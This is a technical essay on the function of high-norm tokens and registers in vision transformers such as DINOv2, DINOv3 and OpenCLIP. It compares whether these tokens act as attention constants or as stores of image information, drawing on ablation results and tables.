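A successful probe doesn't count against the bias account, because a token can contain information that the network never uses.

### Attention output as two sums

Let H be the set of high-norm tokens in an image. The output of an attention head for token i is then

output_i = Σ_{j∈H} a_ij v_j + Σ_{j∉H} a_ij v_j

Suppose that all tokens in H have the same value vector v_H in every image. Write A_i for the total weight they receive from token i, and r_i for the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The output becomes

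output_i = A_i v_H + (1 − A_i) r_i

The first term is constant only if A_i is the same for every token and every image. If A_i varies, the term keeps its direction but changes in length. The head's output can therefore shift from mostly r_i to almost only v_H as a query matches the high-norm tokens' keys better. If v_H is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to a token with a high A_i.

The number of high-norm tokens varies between images, but this has little effect on A_i once A_i is large. If one such token receives nine times as much weight as all normal tokens together, A_i is 0.9. Five identical tokens raise the ratio to 45 to 1, but A_i only to 0.98.

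Real high-norm tokens are not identical, so we can write v_j = v_H + d_j, where d_j is the part that depends on the image:

Σ_{j∈H} a_ij v_j = A_i v_H + Σ_{j∈H} a_ij d_j

Only the first term matters under the bias account, but the memory account depends on the second term, because attention retrieves a token's content through its value vector.

Sun and colleagues plotted the sum over H for LLaMA2-7B, a language model, and found that within a layer it was nearly identical for all receiving tokens and very similar across prompts. For vision transformers, the main evidence comes from replacing the high-norm tokens and measuring the effect.

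### Constants in place of the tokens

Removing high norms could do damage even if the tokens store nothing. In the formula, when A_i is 0.9, the normal tokens contribute only a tenth of their weighted average. Without high-norm tokens, nearly all the weight falls on the normal ones, and their contribution becomes about ten times as large. A head that added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a full-sized vector, which is an input that later layers did not encounter in training.

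Jiang and colleagues tested whether a constant could repair this damage. They first moved the high norms in the Base OpenCLIP model to a test-time register, which left zero-shot accuracy at 71.3 percent. For each attention head, they averaged this register's key and value over 1,000 images. They then removed the register, set the register neurons to zero and gave each head the two averages as a fixed extra key k′ and value v′.

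Accuracy recovered from 55.6 to 71.3 percent, and no layer had high-norm tokens. Since k′ and v′ are the same for every image, they cannot store anything about a particular image. This result is the most direct evidence for the bias account in a model that normally has high-norm patches. Jiang and colleagues call the method preliminary, and the result covers one model and one task.

Sun and colleagues ran a narrower test on the Large CLIP model, changing only the two largest massive activations in layer 13, where such activations first appear. Setting them to zero lowered zero-shot accuracy significantly, while setting them to their average values had a negligible effect. This shows that the two coordinates act as constants. The token's other coordinates could still vary with the image, so they may carry useful information.

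Sun and colleagues also tested DINOv2 models with four trained registers. After every layer, they replaced every coordinate of each register with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in the four model sizes tested, and stayed at 87.0 percent in the giant model. The giant model's result is the most relevant here because that model develops high-norm patches when trained without registers. They got the same result for the extra token in MAE models, but it tells us less about high-norm tokens because the Base and Large versions of MAE have no massive activations.

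Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, extended the test to tasks that use the patch tokens. They overwrote the registers of DINOv2 and DINOv3 models after every block with one of four replacements:

- zeros
- the average register at that layer, computed over 5,000 images
- random noise with the same mean and variance
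- registers from other images in the same batch, shuffled separately at each layer

The table gives their results for the Small models, with DINOv2 first in each cell and DINOv3 second. Patch similarity is the average cosine similarity between a patch token's final vector before and after the replacement.

| Registers | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
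| unchanged | 67.3 / 62.0 | 71.3 / 78.5 | 1 / 1 |
| zeros | 48.4 / 25.4 | 61.7 / 47.6 | 0.605 / 0.584 |
| average | 67.0 / 62.1 | 71.6 / 78.6 | 0.959 / 0.999 |
| noise | 67.0 / 62.0 | 71.5 / 78.6 | 0.955 / 0.998 |
| from other images | 67.8 / 62.0 | 71.2 / 78.6 | 0.952 / 0.998 |

Replacing the registers with zeros lowered DINOv3's accuracy by 36.6 points, while the other replacements made almost no difference. The Base models showed the same pattern. Exchanging registers between images is a particularly good test of the memory account, because each register then holds real content from the wrong image. If [CLS] depended on the registers for the category, this exchange should have lowered its accuracy.

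The results also show that setting tokens to zero can be misleading. These tokens normally have a large fixed component, so the loss mostly reflects an input that the network never received in training. The same caution applies to the loss of 15.7 points in OpenCLIP, which shows that the network depends on the high norms but not that it depends on any stored information.

These experiments have two important gaps. Small and Base DINOv2 models show no high-norm patches at their output even without registers, so their registers may play a smaller role than those of larger models. The tasks are also fairly coarse, and none of the replacement tests used a dataset of similar categories, such as airplane variants or car models, where high-norm tokens had the largest advantage over normal ones in probing.

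### Learning the constant during training

If networks develop high-norm tokens because they need a constant, a network that is given one should not develop them. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model with a learned key k′ and value v′ in every attention head. The model predicted text as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. Most of the attention went to the learned pair, even in the first layers.

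Massive activations still formed in GPT-2 with simpler constants, both when k′ and v′ were fixed at zero and when the model added a learned v′ to the output without a matching key. A constant always added at full strength was evidently not enough to prevent them. This fits the idea of an adjustable switch, since with a learned key, the amount of the constant added depends on the query.

In the DINOv3 experiments of Siméoni and colleagues, by contrast, an attention bias (the same learned pair k′ and v′) left some high-norm patches in place, while four registers removed them all. This is one of the better arguments for the memory account. An attention bias can give every head its own constant, so it should supply constants at least as well as a register, but only a register can also take in information about the image. If the network needed only a constant, it is hard to explain why the registers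 removed the high-norm patches more thoroughly. However, the comparison shows the norms for only three images, and the learned pair may be harder to train.

Task performance doesn't distinguish between the accounts. The next table includes the DINOv3 results and those of Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), who trained Large DINOv2 models in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*. The last column gives the segmentation score on ADE20k.

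| Model | Addition | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | none | 86.4% | 53.2 |
| | four registers | 86.6% | 53.0 |
| | attention bias | 86.5% | 52.7 |
| | learned v′ only (value gating) | 86.3% | 52.2 |
| DINOv2 Large | none | 85.3% | 45.7 |
| | four registers | 85.3% | 45.6 |
| | attention bias | 85.4% | 46.2 |
| DINOv2 Large, [CLS] added after the main blocks | none | 84.0% | 43.5 |
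| | attention bias | 85.2% | 45.3 |

Siméoni and colleagues chose registers, which they say performed best, although the unmodified model scored slightly higher on ADE20k. Most differences are too small to interpret without repeated training runs. Both accounts are also consistent with the unmodified model doing well, since it can use its patch tokens for the same purpose.

The last two rows show a design in which the main blocks process only patch tokens and [CLS] joins them for two final layers. The attention bias raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points in this design, compared with 0.1 in the usual one. One explanation is that [CLS] normally provides part of the constant that the patches need. Comparing the patch norms of the two versions would help to test this, because more patches might have to become high-norm without [CLS] or an attention bias.

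### How image information gets into the tokens

The evidence that high-norm tokens take in information about the image is much stronger than the evidence that the network later retrieves it. When Darcet and colleagues trained a DINOv2 model with one register, the global information moved from the high-norm patches to the register. On Aircraft, a linear probe reached 71.1 percent accuracy on the register, close to the 73.3 percent for high-norm patches in the model without registers. Accuracy on [CLS] and normal patches changed by at most one point.

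The high norms also move into registers, so high norms and global information occur together even in tokens that don't correspond to an image patch. This supports using registers as evidence about high-norm patches, but it doesn't show what either kind of token does for the network.

Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to DINOv2-L that began as a vector of zeros, and an ImageNet probe on its output reached 84.5 percent accuracy. Accuracy was the same when the register started as the average patch token, and 84.6 percent when it started as random noise. The register must therefore have gained all or nearly all of its category information during the forward pass, probably through attention. The activations copied from the register neurons may also contribute, since they vary somewhat between images.

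However, any extra token would take in some image information, because it attends to the patches in every layer. A useful control would be an added token that starts at zero and does not receive the register neurons' activations. If a probe did equally well on that token, it would mean that tokens without a patch accumulate global information anyway, and that the high norm contributes little to this.

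Trained registers also differ in where they get their information. Darcet and colleagues averaged the last-layer attention maps of a model with four registers. The registers attended to wide areas, as [CLS] does, while patch tokens attended to much smaller ones. One register focused more on the image borders, and in individual photographs some registers attended to different objects. These differences would be unnecessary if the registers only provided a constant, but they could still be a by-product of the registers' different starting vectors.

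### One token or several

One test-time register has nearly the same effect on the other tokens as five. Jiang and colleagues compared the vector that one register adds to the other tokens in the last attention layer of DINOv2-L with the vector from up to five registers. The cosine similarity was 0.998 for two registers and 0.985 for five, an angle of about 10 degrees. If high-norm tokens served as storage, we might expect several to do more than one.

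This result fits the bias account but is a weak test of the memory account. The experiment randomly divided the activations of the same register neurons among the five registers, so they did not receive more to store. The network had also been trained without registers, so it could not have learned separate uses for them.

Jiang and colleagues built one synthetic token from a model's four trained registers by taking the value with the largest magnitude in each coordinate. The vector this token added to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 to the vector the registers had added. Jiang and colleagues conclude that holding large activations may be the registers' main role, but probably not their only one.

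The missing part may come from having several constants rather than from memory. Four registers can provide four different constants, and each head can draw on them in different proportions. Heads could not do this with a single synthetic token that mixes the registers' coordinates, even if none of the registers varied between images. Replacing each register with its own average across images and repeating the comparison would distinguish the two explanations. If the similarity were close to 1, the missing part would come from having several constants.

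Darcet and colleagues trained Large DINOv2 models with up to 16 registers. One register removed the visible artifacts, but ImageNet accuracy continued to improve with more. This improvement could come from the additional storage, constants, or computation that each register provides.

### What [CLS] takes from registers and patches

The memory account holds only if other tokens retrieve what the high-norm tokens store. Lappe and Giese looked for this in the last attention layer of DINOv2 models with registers. In the Small and Base models, [CLS] attended mainly to patches, but in the Large and giant models it attended more to registers. In the giant model, [CLS] attended mainly to patches for some images and almost ignored them for others.

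When [CLS] could use only patches, the relative positions of its outputs for different images barely changed in the two smaller models. In the giant model, registers alone preserved these positions better than patches alone. A classifier trained on one normal [CLS] output per ImageNet category also did poorly on the patch-only outputs of the two larger models. In one example, the patches' contribution was almost perpendicular to the layer's full output (cosine −0.0092).

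Lappe and Giese conclude that large models draw their global representation mainly from registers. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues' result, in which replacing the giant model's registers with constants did not reduce accuracy.

The two results are compatible if the attention weights carry the information. The giant model has 24 heads, so [CLS] assigns 96 weights to the four registers in the last layer, and these weights can vary with the image even if the registers don't. Repeating Lappe and Giese's experiment with averaged registers would show how much of their result remains.

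[CLS] may also have little left to retrieve by that point. Lappe and Giese found that in the giant model without registers, the last attention layer barely changes the [CLS] vector, whereas in the smaller models the vector changes a lot in the last layer. [CLS] can accumulate global information from layer to layer, so the copy in the high-norm tokens may be redundant. If retrieval matters, it is therefore more likely to matter in the middle layers. But Sun and colleagues replaced the registers in those layers too, so their result is also evidence against retrieval there, at least for ImageNet.

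Parodi and colleagues found that setting [CLS] to zero in the Small DINOv2 model without registers lowered the segmentation score from 70.8 to 33.7. With registers, the score fell by only 0.7 points. They conclude that registers make the patch tokens less dependent on [CLS].

Their own warning about zeros also applies here. Without registers, [CLS] may provide the constant that the patches need, and replacing [CLS] with zeros would remove it. If [CLS] does provide this constant, that would also help explain why the Small DINOv2 model can do without high-norm patches. Replacing [CLS] with its average and measuring segmentation would test the idea. Parodi and colleagues made this replacement for classification, and accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, but this was inevitable because the classifier's only input was [CLS], which was then the same for every image.

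Marouani and colleagues found that removing high-norm tokens does not end the conflict between global and local information. They gave [CLS] and the patches separate normalization layers throughout the network, and separate query, key and value matrices in the first third of the blocks. The ADE20k score rose from 45.7 to 47.3 without registers, from 45.6 to 47.5 with four registers, and from 46.2 to 48.4 with an attention bias. The gain was no smaller with registers or an attention bias, which remove high-norm patches. This suggests that these patches are not the main way global information harms local features.

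### Values in OpenCLIP

Attention can retrieve only what the value matrix passes on. When Darcet and colleagues ran the object-finding method LOST on an OpenCLIP model without registers, spots appeared in the background of the key and query maps but not the value maps. They suggest that the high-norm component lies in the null space of the value matrix, meaning the matrix maps it to zero. Jiang and colleagues also saw much less background noise in the value maps.

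This would make a high-norm token very good at turning a head off. Its key would still attract attention, but its large coordinates would add nothing to the output. LayerNorm has already shrunk the other coordinates, so v_H in the formula above would be close to zero, apart from any constant that the layer adds to every token's value. The head's output would then shrink toward zero as A_i approached 1. Baxevanakis and colleagues did find clusters with low value norms and high output norms in a Base OpenCLIP model.

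The value maps don't rule out that high-norm tokens serve as memory. The value matrix may block only the large fixed component, which would otherwise mask the stored information, and pass on the smaller coordinates, where the image information is likely to be. The maps are also qualitative, and they show how similar the patches' values are, not how much information attention carries from each patch. It would be more informative to measure how much the value vectors of high-norm tokens vary between images in every layer after the tokens form.

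### Whether both accounts can hold

Most of a high-norm token's length comes from a fixed vector, which can attract attention and provide a constant. The much smaller remainder varies with the image and can store information about it, so the same token can serve both purposes.

The accounts conflict only in their stronger forms. Sun and colleagues write that registers learn values independent of the input image, which can't be literally true if a probe can identify the image's category from a register. Darcet and colleagues claim that the network retrieves what it stores, but the replacement experiments gave no evidence that it needs to retrieve this information for ImageNet classification or segmentation. The evidence is stronger that the tokens supply a constant, because the network fails without it and recovers when researchers put it back.

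Still, the image-specific part reaches other tokens. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers in DINOv2 Small with registers from other images, the final patch tokens rotated by about 18 degrees on average, although the scores barely changed. In DINOv3, the angle was only about 4 degrees. The second term in the formula is therefore not zero in DINOv2, but the tasks tested so far don't seem to depend on it.

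A harder test would use DINOv2-g on Aircraft, where a classifier on [CLS] reaches 87.3 percent accuracy. From layer 15 on, one could replace every high-norm patch token with the average high-norm token at that layer, which would preserve the constant and remove whatever the tokens had stored. If [CLS] accuracy stayed near 87 percent, the network would not need the stored information even to distinguish similar airplanes. A clear drop would be the first direct evidence that the network retrieves it.
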